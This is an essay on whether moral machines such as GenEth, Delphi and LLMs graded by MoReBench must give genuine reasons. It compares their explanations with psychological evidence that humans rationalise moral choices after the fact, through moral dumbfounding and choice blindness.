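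The program also reports a contradiction when the ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. They then have to name a feature that separates the cases or score an existing one more finely, which can bring out a reason they would otherwise have left unstated.

But much of the moral judgment is in the scores. The Andersons built a prototype for a small robot that reminded patients to take their medicine, and an overseer had to enter how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) note that GenEth can justify a choice by referring to its principle, but that case studies of such systems either assess the situation in very simple ways or supply the information ready-made. The same is true of Arkin's ethical governor.

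To test GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas from four fields, including driving and medication. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every dilemma. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist's answers, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. GenEth had already learned from about 60 per cent of the dilemmas.

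This test compares verdicts but not the reasons for them, so a program that stored the 28 answers would do as well. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) discusses a similar weakness in the earlier Moral Turing Test, which gives two systems the same moral status if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A machine could pass by memorising enough cases, and nobody could then rely on it in a new case.

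### Guarini's network of killings

Marcello Guarini's 2006 network learned from cases without deriving a principle. According to Wallach's *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007), Guarini trained it on 22 short cases and then tested it on another 38. One training case, in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, was labeled permissible, while another, in which Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, was labeled impermissible. Wallach calls the network "relatively good" at classifying cases but gives no score, and random guessing would get about half of them right. He adds that the network could learn a bias about men or women unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things.

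The network gave no rationale for its verdicts, and Wallach reports that Guarini thought more developed moral machines would need one. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) later argued that the network did contain reasons of a sort. Such a network turns each case into a pattern of activity in its intermediate units. The activity levels can be treated as coordinates, so that each case is a point in a space and cases with similar patterns lie close together. Guarini interprets this space as structured by implicit reasons, which the network cannot represent or give.

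He suggests that other processes could use the space to reason from similar cases. A second program might look up the nearest training case and report that killing Jill for money resembles killing Jack for an inheritance, which would be a precedent much like the ones GenEth can cite. But two cases may be close together in the space because both killings are for money or because both killers are called Jack. Someone would have to change the names and run the network again to find out which.

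### Can moral competence be put into rules?

Anyone who demands explicit rules from a moral machine assumes that good moral judgment can be written down as rules, which moral particularists doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) says Jonathan Dancy has done most to defend a radical version of the view, and calls holism about reasons the most prominent argument for it. According to holism, a consideration that favours an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but may be a reason not to make it at a funeral.

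In GenEth, by contrast, respect for the driver's autonomy always counts in favour of leaving her in control. If she is steering at a pedestrian she hates, the program can still recommend that the car take control, because preventing harm outweighs her autonomy. A particularist could agree with that verdict but deny that her autonomy gave the car any reason to hold back. On that view, the program's justification for the right verdict would be partly wrong.

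If particularists are right, requiring moral machines to follow explicit principles could exclude a machine that judges individual cases well, while allowing one that follows bad principles people can inspect.

Generalists, who defend moral principles, reply that holism is compatible with rules, because the ways circumstances change a reason might follow a pattern that someone could write down. Some particularists compare moral judgment to perception, because an experienced person just sees what a situation calls for. But people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, and grammar may still have rules.

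Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without principles. A network arguably can support his view even though its weights fix a verdict for every input, as a rule would. Both sides in the debate generally agree that a formula linking every possible set of facts to a verdict isn't a moral principle, because it would be enormously long, full of irrelevant detail and no help in explaining anything. A large network's weights are much like such a formula.

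Guarini's reply, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, therefore concerns standards that are short and simple enough for a person to survey. A contributory standard, such as "saving innocent lives counts in favour", specifies how one feature bears on a case without settling the verdict. He argues that such standards can express how cases resemble each other, and he uses his networks to question Dancy's suggestion. He also doubts that Dancy can explain why similarity comes in degrees, as when someone argues that one case is more like a second case than a third.

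This is only a partial reply. A one-line case about Jack and Jill contains few details that could matter, so it isn't surprising that short standards describe what the network does. The same standards might fail on the full case file of a real killing.

Particularism is also compatible with demanding reasons. Particularists and their opponents agree that an action can be wrong only because of some other feature it has. We can therefore ask a particularist who calls a remark cruel what made it cruel on this occasion. A rejected mortgage applicant can likewise ask a bank what led it to reject this application, without asking for a rule that covers everybody.

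### Delphi's verdicts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi, a neural network, on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdworkers. Users typed in a situation, and Delphi returned a short verdict. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Delphi matched the collection's judgments 92.8 per cent of the time on examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, the leading language model of the day. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was prone to biases and inconsistencies. Its public demonstration nevertheless attracted more than four million queries.

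A person could sometimes guess the reason for Delphi's answer from its wording. For example, it called throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude". But when it answered only "It's wrong", a person could find out what made the difference only by trying other wordings, as a bank's auditor might try other addresses.

The deeper difficulty is that Delphi predicts what people would say, which is why Jiang and colleagues call it a descriptive model. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) compares such systems to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The program would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and would not be competent at mathematics. The paper also cites a 2022 study in which researchers reversed language models' moral verdicts by rewording the cases without changing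 their moral content.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues audited Delphi soon after its release and criticised the whole idea of a program that takes any text and returns a moral verdict. They argued that machine ethics should concentrate on current and near-future uses of technology, with transparency, democratic values and clear accountability. Accountability is a particular problem for Delphi because nobody can ask the crowd behind its 1.7 million judgments why the bear should have lived. GenEth's principle, by contrast, comes from the verdicts of a few ethicists, who can defend them or change their minds.

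### A second program that supplies the reasons

If a network cannot give reasons, its makers could add a program that does. In their research manifesto *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) propose this for systems such as self-driving cars and credit scoring. They base the proposal on research suggesting that people often act on intuition and find reasons afterwards. They argue that society can ignore a person's original motive if her action and her later reasons both meet its moral and legal standards. In their view, the same holds for a machine, so "transparency is not needed as long as the system generates post-hoc reasons".

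One version of Benzmüller and Lomfeld's design uses formal logic. Like Arkin's governor, it encodes laws and moral standards and controls what the opaque system does, but it also searches for arguments that would justify the proposed action. The other version trains a second neural network, a "reasoning net", to produce reasons for the output of the first. They admit that this network would be opaque too, but think this matters less if its reasons are coherent and comply with the prescribed standards.

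Does this design control the network's decisions, or only rationalise them? The bank can honestly call the output a justification, but it would be rationalising if it told the applicant that these were the reasons the network had acted on, unless someone had checked. Benzmüller and Lomfeld allow the logical version to justify a decision "with an alternative argument", so the justification can differ from the network's actual reasons even when the design works as intended.

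The layer constrains decisions only when it fails to find a justification, and a search for supporting reasons can succeed too easily. Suppose ten independent considerations are relevant to a mortgage application, and each has a one-in-five chance of supporting any given wrongful refusal. At least one will support the refusal in 89 per cent of cases (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The layer therefore has to show that the reasons for a decision outweigh the reasons against it, which is much harder than finding one reason in its favour.

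A bank could measure this by giving the layer decisions that the bank knows are wrong, including correct decisions that it has reversed for the test. Suppose the network makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the layer justifies 98 per cent of the right ones. If it also justifies 95 per cent of the wrong ones, 977 decisions get through and 9.7 per cent of those are wrong, barely better than the 10 per cent without the layer. If it justifies only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, 2.2 per cent of the decisions that get through are wrong. In the second case the layer is a real control, even if its reasons have nothing to do with how the network decided.

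Passing this test would not rule out discrimination. Suppose the network refuses people from Harbour, and for each of them the layer finds a debt ratio slightly above the bank's guideline. Each refusal is permissible on its own, but if the network approves people from Hill with the same ratio, the bank is using the guideline only against Harbour. To catch this, the layer has to apply every reason it gives to all the other applicants and flag any conflicting approvals. An auditor could also lower the debt ratio in a refused application and rerun the network. If the refusal stands and the layer produces a new reason, the first reason was not what kept the applicant from getting the mortgage.

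Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, avoid the problem by using the same principles to make a decision and to explain it. Their example is a hospital robot that could resuscitate a patient now but would then lack the power to return to its charger. If other emergencies are likely later, maximising expected benefit could send the robot to recharge while the patient dies. They would instead constrain the robot with an explicit, ranked set of moral principles. If a principle about the patient at hand makes it stay, the same principle appears in the explanation. This guarantees a connection between decision and explanation that Benzmüller and Lomfeld's layer lacks, but somebody has to write the principles first, and a particularist will doubt that anyone can write enough of them.

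### Grading the reasoning of language models

Language models write a verdict and an argument for it in the same reply, and researchers have begun to grade the argument. Kilov and colleagues gave six models and 22 members of the public 12 moral cases from earlier studies. They asked which features of each case mattered, how much and why, what the overall judgment should be, and what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers.

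No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of these tasks, although the researchers had picked the best human answer for each case. GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five, but the differences were small. GPT-4o's lead at identifying the relevant features was 0.33 on a log-odds scale, which means people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

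The researchers then wrote new cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying those features. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The reversal still shows how much a neatly written test case helps a model by selecting the morally important facts in advance. In a mortgage file or a drone's video feed, the model has to find those facts itself.

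*MoReBench* (2025) uses a more detailed marking scheme, with 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy for 1,000 dilemmas. The experts weighted each criterion from −3, for a critically harmful feature of an answer, to +3, for a critically important one. Another language model checks which criteria each answer meets. Across 14 models, the reasoning before the final answer met 81.1 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9 per cent of those on weighing conflicting considerations. These figures come from the paper's table of results; its text gives lower averages, including 41.5 per cent for weighing considerations. The models' scores had almost no correlation with their results on mathematics and programming tests.

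In a check on the marking scheme, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 dilemmas. Their average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. A fair test of reasoning should score both sides similarly when more than one answer is defensible, but this also means that a high score doesn't show whether the conclusion is right.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think *MoReBench* underrates the models. When they asked models to write the marking criteria, the leading ones covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. After they had these criteria rewritten, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

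Their complaint about the criteria is fair, but the new scores are weak evidence of good reasoning. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models being graded. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A test that gives them such similar scores may mostly measure whether a model mentions the usual considerations. Zhu and Lazar themselves say their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

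In a 2026 *Nature* article, summarised in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). What they call the facsimile problem is that a model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another difficulty they raise, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. Part of *MoReBench* illustrates this by asking models to reason within a prescribed theory. The models averaged 65.9 per cent for Kantian ethics and 64.8 per cent for utilitarianism, although the two theories often disagree about what to do.

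Researchers can look for a model's commitments by changing a detail that should not affect its verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. If such a detail changes a verdict and the model's argument doesn't mention it, the argument is unfaithful, like a chain of thought that leaves out a planted hint.

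How convincing readers find a language model's moral advice is a poor guide to the model's reasoning, because readers cannot see whether it would have defended the opposite advice equally well. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, which found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise, but this finding concerns what readers thought of the advice.

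If a model defends refusing a mortgage by citing the applicant's debts and the risk that she would lose her home, she can check the figures and the bank can check how often people with such debts default. If the facts are right and the reasoning is sound, the refusal is justified, however the model reached it. But if the bank asked in a new conversation for the best case for approving her, it might get one that reads just as well. Her lawyer would learn more from the files of people with the same debts whom the model approved than from either argument.

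## After-the-fact rationalisation in human moral choice

People can also sincerely defend a moral choice with an argument that played no part in it. Psychologists test for this by secretly influencing a person's choice and then asking why she made it, much as researchers plant hints in a language model's prompt. If she leaves out the known influence and cites something else, her account is at best incomplete.

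### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the most famous example, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) told 52 passers-by in a shop that they were running a consumer survey and asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

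Any shopper who cited better quality was mistaken, because the pairs did not differ in quality. It is harder to say what influenced a particular shopper, because about 13 of the 52 would have picked the right-most pair even if position had made no difference, and the experiment can't distinguish them from the shoppers who were swayed by position.

Nisbett and Wilson also draw on research closer to morality. Bibb Latané and John Darley staged emergencies, such as the sound of someone in another room apparently having an epileptic seizure. The more people overheard it, the less likely each was to help. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had affected them, and the participants persistently said no.

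Nisbett and Wilson think that a person who explains her choice applies a general theory about what usually leads to such a choice, as an outsider would, rather than finding the cause by introspection. To test this, they gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shorter version predicted much the same effect, so reading the description had apparently given the first group no special knowledge of how it affected them.

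On this theory, people's explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and is the sort of thing people expect to have that effect. A woman who says she jumped because of a loud bang is right, and so is an onlooker who gives the same explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out to be no better than the participants' reports. They also admit that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics soon added that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows found clear evidence that the participants had some access to their own mental processes.

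*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that sceptics confuse a decision process with the causes of that process. Suppose a shopper chose the last pair of stockings because it felt finer, and it felt finer because she handled it last. She correctly reports its feel as her reason for choosing it, and is ignorant only of what made it feel that way. The stockings study can't distinguish her from a shopper who chose on impulse and made up the fineness afterwards, and only the second is rationalising.

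### Verdicts that survive their reasons

Moral dumbfounding is holding to a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy introduced the term in *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), a Lund University departmental report that was never peer reviewed. They interviewed 30 or 31 students at the University of Virginia (later papers differ on the number).

According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, each student heard three stories and received two requests. In one story, the Heinz dilemma, a man steals a drug to save his wife, and the researchers expected students to reason about it calmly. The other stories concerned incest and cannibalism, and the requests were to drink juice after someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it and to sign a paper handing over one's soul after death. The researchers expected these to provoke strong reactions that students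 would struggle to explain.

In the incest story, two siblings, Julie and Mark, have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer playing devil's advocate answered each objection with a detail from the story. When a student mentioned birth defects, for instance, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. The share of students who said the siblings' behaviour was acceptable rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end. The other 68 per cent still condemned it, and many said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

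In an interview with Sommers (2005), Jonathan Haidt said that some students were puzzled and a little flustered. Others, whom his co-author Scott Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded", said with full poise that it was just wrong.

The evidence of rationalisation is in the reasons a student gives before she admits that she has none, since the admission itself is not a rationalisation. If she condemned the siblings because of the risk of birth defects, being told that pregnancy was impossible should have changed her mind. Since it didn't, birth defects were probably not her actual reason, or at least not her only one. This inference holds only if she believed the interviewer.

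### Haidt's social intuitionist model

In Haidt (2001), *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Julie and Mark introduce a general theory of moral judgment. The older tradition, associated with Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, held that people reach moral verdicts by conscious reasoning. Haidt's model reverses the usual order. Suppose a woman called Anna hears the story and then discusses it with her friend Ben:

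1. Anna has an intuition. A sense that the act is wrong appears in her mind, without any awareness of weighing evidence.
2. If she has to defend her verdict, she searches for reasons that support it.
3. She gives Ben those reasons. If they move him, they do so by producing a new intuition in him.
4. Her verdict can also influence Ben without any reasons, because people tend to fall in with their friends.
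5. Occasionally Anna reasons her way to a verdict and overrides her intuition.
6. Occasionally, too, she thinks the case over, perhaps by imagining herself as Julie, and this produces a second intuition that competes with the first.

Haidt considers the first four steps of his model the ordinary ones. He expects reasoning to override intuition mainly when the intuition is weak and the person is good at reasoning. So the model gives reasoning a role in moral life, but mostly through conversation, where people may change views they would never have changed alone.

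*Moral judgment as information processing* points out that the model combines two claims that need separate evidence: that moral reasoning comes after the verdict, and that intuition or emotion produces the verdict. Much of the evidence that people reason towards conclusions they favour comes from judgments about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are, whereas moral judgments are often about strangers. Still, people refuse to consider trade-offs once they see an issue as moral, and their moral views bias how fair they think a legal procedure is.

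### Did the dumbfounded students have reasons?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable they found parts of a story in which two siblings have sex and suffer no harm. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

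A student who thinks the siblings will be hurt has a good reason to disapprove. But if an interviewer has insisted that no harm occurred, she may think she isn't allowed to mention harm again. To test this, Royzman and colleagues interviewed another 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of the 21 changed their verdict, and 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so by the usual signs they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe that the siblings' night together would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students involved explained that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

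For their last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who had no reason to disapprove. Of 53, only 14 both accepted that the siblings were unharmed and believed that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had disapproved. In follow-up interviews, one explained that he had only been describing the social norm, and two each changed an answer to remove the conflict. The fourth saw the contradiction but kept his verdict, so the team counted one dumbfounded student in 53, or 1.9 per cent.

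The study cannot show that dumbfounding is as rare as that figure suggests, because 39 of the 53 could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they said about Julie and Mark. Of the 14 who could, one student did, a rate of 7 per cent.

A person can also have a reason for a verdict without having reached the verdict because of it. A student who ticks a box saying that the siblings will be hurt may have condemned them because she believed this, or she may have condemned them first and then assumed that something so wrong must do harm. Royzman and colleagues concede that people often infer harm from wrongness, but reply that a sincere belief in harm still gives the student a reason, wherever the belief came from. This is a good answer to the charge that she has no reason for her verdict, but it leaves open whether her belief in harm caused the verdict or resulted from it.

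Cillian McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, reports three studies that reliably produced dumbfounding in the laboratory. In further studies, he found that people often failed to state the principles that supposedly guided them, and did not apply those principles consistently in other cases. For instance, someone who condemns the siblings because of a possible harm ought to object to other activities with a similar risk. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, say that the criteria Royzman's team used wrongly excluded about half of the participants they were applied to, compared with under 10 per cent for the criteria McHugh's group developed.

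McHugh and colleagues then tried the stories outside the West. In the Chinese part of the research, 42 students read four stories and another 123 read only the one about cannibalism. After three counterarguments, each student had to say that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounding. The researchers found it in China, in India and in a sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Dumbfounding is therefore probably real, though less common than the first interviews suggested. The measure still has the problem that Royzman's interviews exposed, because a student who thinks the counterarguments bar her from giving her real reason may also say that she can't think of one.

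In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh's group explains moral dumbfounding without appealing to a flash of disgust. They propose that people learn to class taboo acts as wrong without discussing why, since anyone who raises the subject usually gets a grimace and a change of topic. In January 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without debating the arguments. If this account is right, dumbfounding shows how someone learned a moral rule and is weaker evidence that feelings produce moral verdicts. In Royzman's last study, disgust did not predict disapproval once the analysis controlled for whether students believed the siblings' relationship would survive.

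### Switched photographs and reversed opinions

Experiments like the stockings study show only that a group was influenced. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was very widely cited but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. As a remedy, they offered their own method, choice blindness, which lets experimenters observe individuals giving reasons for a choice they did not make.

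Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The figure was at most 26 per cent when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed. The switch was no easier to spot when the two faces looked very different.

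Some of the explanations could not have been true. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations reflected the original choice, as when a person praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph he was holding. Independent raters found explanations of switched choices, on average, as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of unswitched ones.

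If true and false explanations sound alike, that shows only that a listener can't tell them apart. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" on which this resemblance casts suspicion on ordinary explanations too, but most people who say they picked a woman for her smile may well be right. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish what causes the effect. People may have forgotten the first face, or trusted the card in their hand over their memory, which is usually sensible because photographs seldom change.

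In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) adapted the trick from faces to moral opinions. They recruited 160 people in a park in Sweden, and each rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One group rated general principles, and the other rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. As participants turned the pages, a glued slip of paper came away from the first page and exposed reversed versions of two statements beside their original ratings. A participant who had strongly agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked the participant to read the reversed statement aloud and explain their view.

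Participants caught 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, counting cases where they said only later that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of people missed at least one of their two reversals. Even when the original rating had been one of the strongest, a 1 or a 9, about a third of the reversals went unnoticed. Raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts, and they agreed unanimously that 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

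On some of the statements, a person could argue sincerely for both sides. One principle was that being moral means following society's rules rather than weighing consequences, and the reversed version was that it means weighing consequences regardless of the rules. Someone who thinks both matter could reject each statement with good arguments and never contradict herself. But this cannot explain most of the result, because people missed reversals about equally often on all the statements, including the one on surveillance, where the two versions conflict directly. Even there, a thoughtful person knows considerations on both sides, so she may believe what she says in favour of surveillance, although it cannot be the reason she ticked the box against it.

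*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, which used political statements in Argentina, also found that participants were less confident about answers the researchers had switched, even when they did not report the switch. The paper's full title describes this as "unconscious detection of self-deception". Switching answers did not change voting intentions. By contrast, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cite earlier findings that people come to like an option more within seconds of being handed it by mistake, though they say many questions about the effect remain open.

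Hall and colleagues note that their result is also awkward for Haidt. It supports his claim that people construct moral arguments after the fact. But if a gut feeling had produced the original opinion, the reversed statement should have felt wrong, and for about half the reversals participants didn't report that it did. Haidt could reply that a survey item about the relative importance of welfare and personal integrity is too abstract to provoke much feeling. That would save his model, but he would have to admit that many moral opinions don't come from strong intuitions.

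### Principles that people can report

Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser examined the question for individual moral principles in their 2006 paper *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. They gave online volunteers pairs of dilemmas that differed in only one respect, to see whether a given principle affected people's verdicts. Anyone who judged the two cases differently then had to explain why.

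The experiment tested three principles. People judged harm caused by action worse than harm caused by inaction, and about four in five could cite that difference to explain their verdicts. They judged harm worse if it involved physical contact with the victim, and about three in five could explain this, though some added that contact ought not to matter. They also judged harm caused as a side effect less severely than the same harm used as a means to an end, as when a man pushes a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to stop it hitting five others. Only about a third could identify this difference.

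We learn more from people's failures to explain their verdicts than from their successes. Most people's verdicts followed a principle about means and side effects that they could not state, so the explanations they gave were incomplete. Someone who correctly cites the difference between acting and failing to act might have used it to reach her verdict, or might have noticed it afterwards by comparing the two cases, as a bystander could. Either way, her explanation matches what influenced the verdicts, unlike the shoppers' explanations.

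A better way to test whether reasons affect a moral verdict is to change the reasons and see if the verdict changes. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene did this in 2012, in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, using Julie and Mark again. Some participants read a strong argument for tolerating what the siblings did, which said that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, a risk that doesn't apply to a couple using contraception. Others read a weak argument, that the act would add to the amount of love in the world. The quality of the argument made little difference when people answered straight away, but when they had to wait two minutes first, those who had read the strong argument were more accepting.

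After two minutes' thought, a good argument did better than a bad one, which should not have happened if reasons only ever justified a verdict already reached. In another experiment, the same researchers found that people who had first worked on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several. (One puzzle asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.) Both experiments asked people to judge invented cases, and Haidt's model can accommodate the first result because someone else supplied the argument. The original dumbfounding interviews also contain some evidence that reasoning can change a verdict, since the share of people who accepted the siblings' behaviour rose by 12 percentage points under questioning.

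Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, attribute moral judgment to several psychological systems. Dual-process theories, now influential, likewise hold that intuition and deliberation both produce verdicts, under different conditions. If so, one has to find out which produced any particular verdict.

### How much of moral judgment the experiments cover

The strongest evidence that people give false explanations for their choices comes from studies of choices between stockings or between faces, which hardly matter to the person choosing. Studies of moral choice mostly use invented cases. Much of the work on dumbfounding depends on a single story about incest, designed to remove the usual reasons for disapproval. The choice blindness studies of moral opinion tested answers on a questionnaire, given to a friendly stranger in a park. Many of the participants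 were students, and nobody in the studies of moral verdicts had to live with the consequences of a decision.

People often deliberate before making a moral choice. A nurse deciding whether to report a colleague may think about it for a week, talk to her husband and change her mind twice. A judge drafts reasons before giving a verdict and sometimes finds that they don't support the verdict she had in mind. None of these experiments followed decisions of this kind, so they don't show how often the reasons people give for them are false.

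These findings do show that a sincere, fluent and confident person can be wrong about why she judged as she did, and that she and her listener may both have no sign of the error. They also suggest when to expect such errors. A loan officer who works through a checklist is considering factors that are in plain view and widely thought to matter, so by Nisbett and Wilson's theory her account should usually be accurate. Research that Plunkett and colleagues cite also found that people can describe quite well how they weigh the features of a choice. But if the officer's dislike of an accent affected her decision, Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that she will leave it out of her account, because she doesn't think such things influence her. Anyone who holds machines to the standard that people meet would have to say which of these situations sets it.

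### What rationalising might be for

In "Rationalization is rational" (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2020), Cushman argues that inventing reasons after acting helps people learn from their own behaviour. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which can contain good information even when nobody has reasoned it out. When a person invents the beliefs and desires that would have made her action rational, and then adopts them, she turns some of that information into a form she can reason with. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction, because the reasoning never took place but the beliefs may still be true.

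Suppose a council official has always refused gifts from builders because her colleagues do. When someone asks her why, she says that gifts would bias her decisions. She had never thought of this before, so her answer is a rationalisation of her past refusals. But the norm against gifts probably survived because gifts do bias officials, and she now has a reason she can apply to cases the norm never covered. When a builder offers her daughter a summer job the next month, the official sees that the offer raises the same problem.

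Rationalisation is beneficial only if the behaviour contains something worth extracting. A loan officer who refuses people because he dislikes their accents, and then persuades himself that such people are careless with money, has turned a prejudice into a belief he can apply more widely. Cushman's theory explains why a mind that rationalises might do better on the whole than one that doesn't, but it gives the officer no way to tell which of his habits are wise.

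In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that rationalising has a social purpose. On their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to assess others' attempts to persuade them. They therefore expect people to find arguments for their own side easily, to be satisfied with weak ones, and to be much more demanding of other people's arguments. Someone who looked only for support would reason poorly alone but might do well in a discussion, where the other side looks for the flaws. Mercier and Sperber point to the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that most people get wrong alone and most groups get right after talking it over.

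Mercier later tested the theory with Emmanuel Trouche and the researchers who had studied choice blindness, in *The selective laziness of reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. They then assessed what they believed were other people's arguments, one of which was secretly their own. Of those who did not notice, more than half rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer. So people who accept their own poor arguments can often recognise them as poor when they think someone else wrote them.

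These problems had correct answers, whereas many moral disputes have no answer that both sides accept. People who already agree may also just give one another more arguments for what they all believe. Cushman's account suggests that the official who refuses gifts can learn something by working out alone what would make sense of her habit, while Mercier and Sperber would expect her to be too easily satisfied with her answer until she had to defend it to a colleague who accepts gifts.

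## Whether machines are held to a stricter standard than people

The shoppers who praised a pair of stockings and the students who condemned Julie and Mark gave sincere reasons, some of which had probably not influenced their judgments. Courts and employers rely on accounts like these every day. A bank that rejects a neural network because nobody can reconstruct its reasoning seems to hold the network to a standard that the bank's own loan officers could not meet.

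John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan make this complaint in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Their argument for parity has three premises:

1. Human decision-makers are opaque too, because they can't observe the processes behind their decisions and often mistake their own motives.
2. We accept from them reasons stated in terms of beliefs and aims, and such reasons are good enough for most purposes.
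3. The standard of explanation should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides.

It follows that we should ask no more of machines than reasons of the same kind.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise with psychology experiments and evidence about judges. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent that supports it. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of which witness to believe. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner similarly finds "comparative bias" in the complaint that neural networks are inscrutable, since people are inscrutable too.

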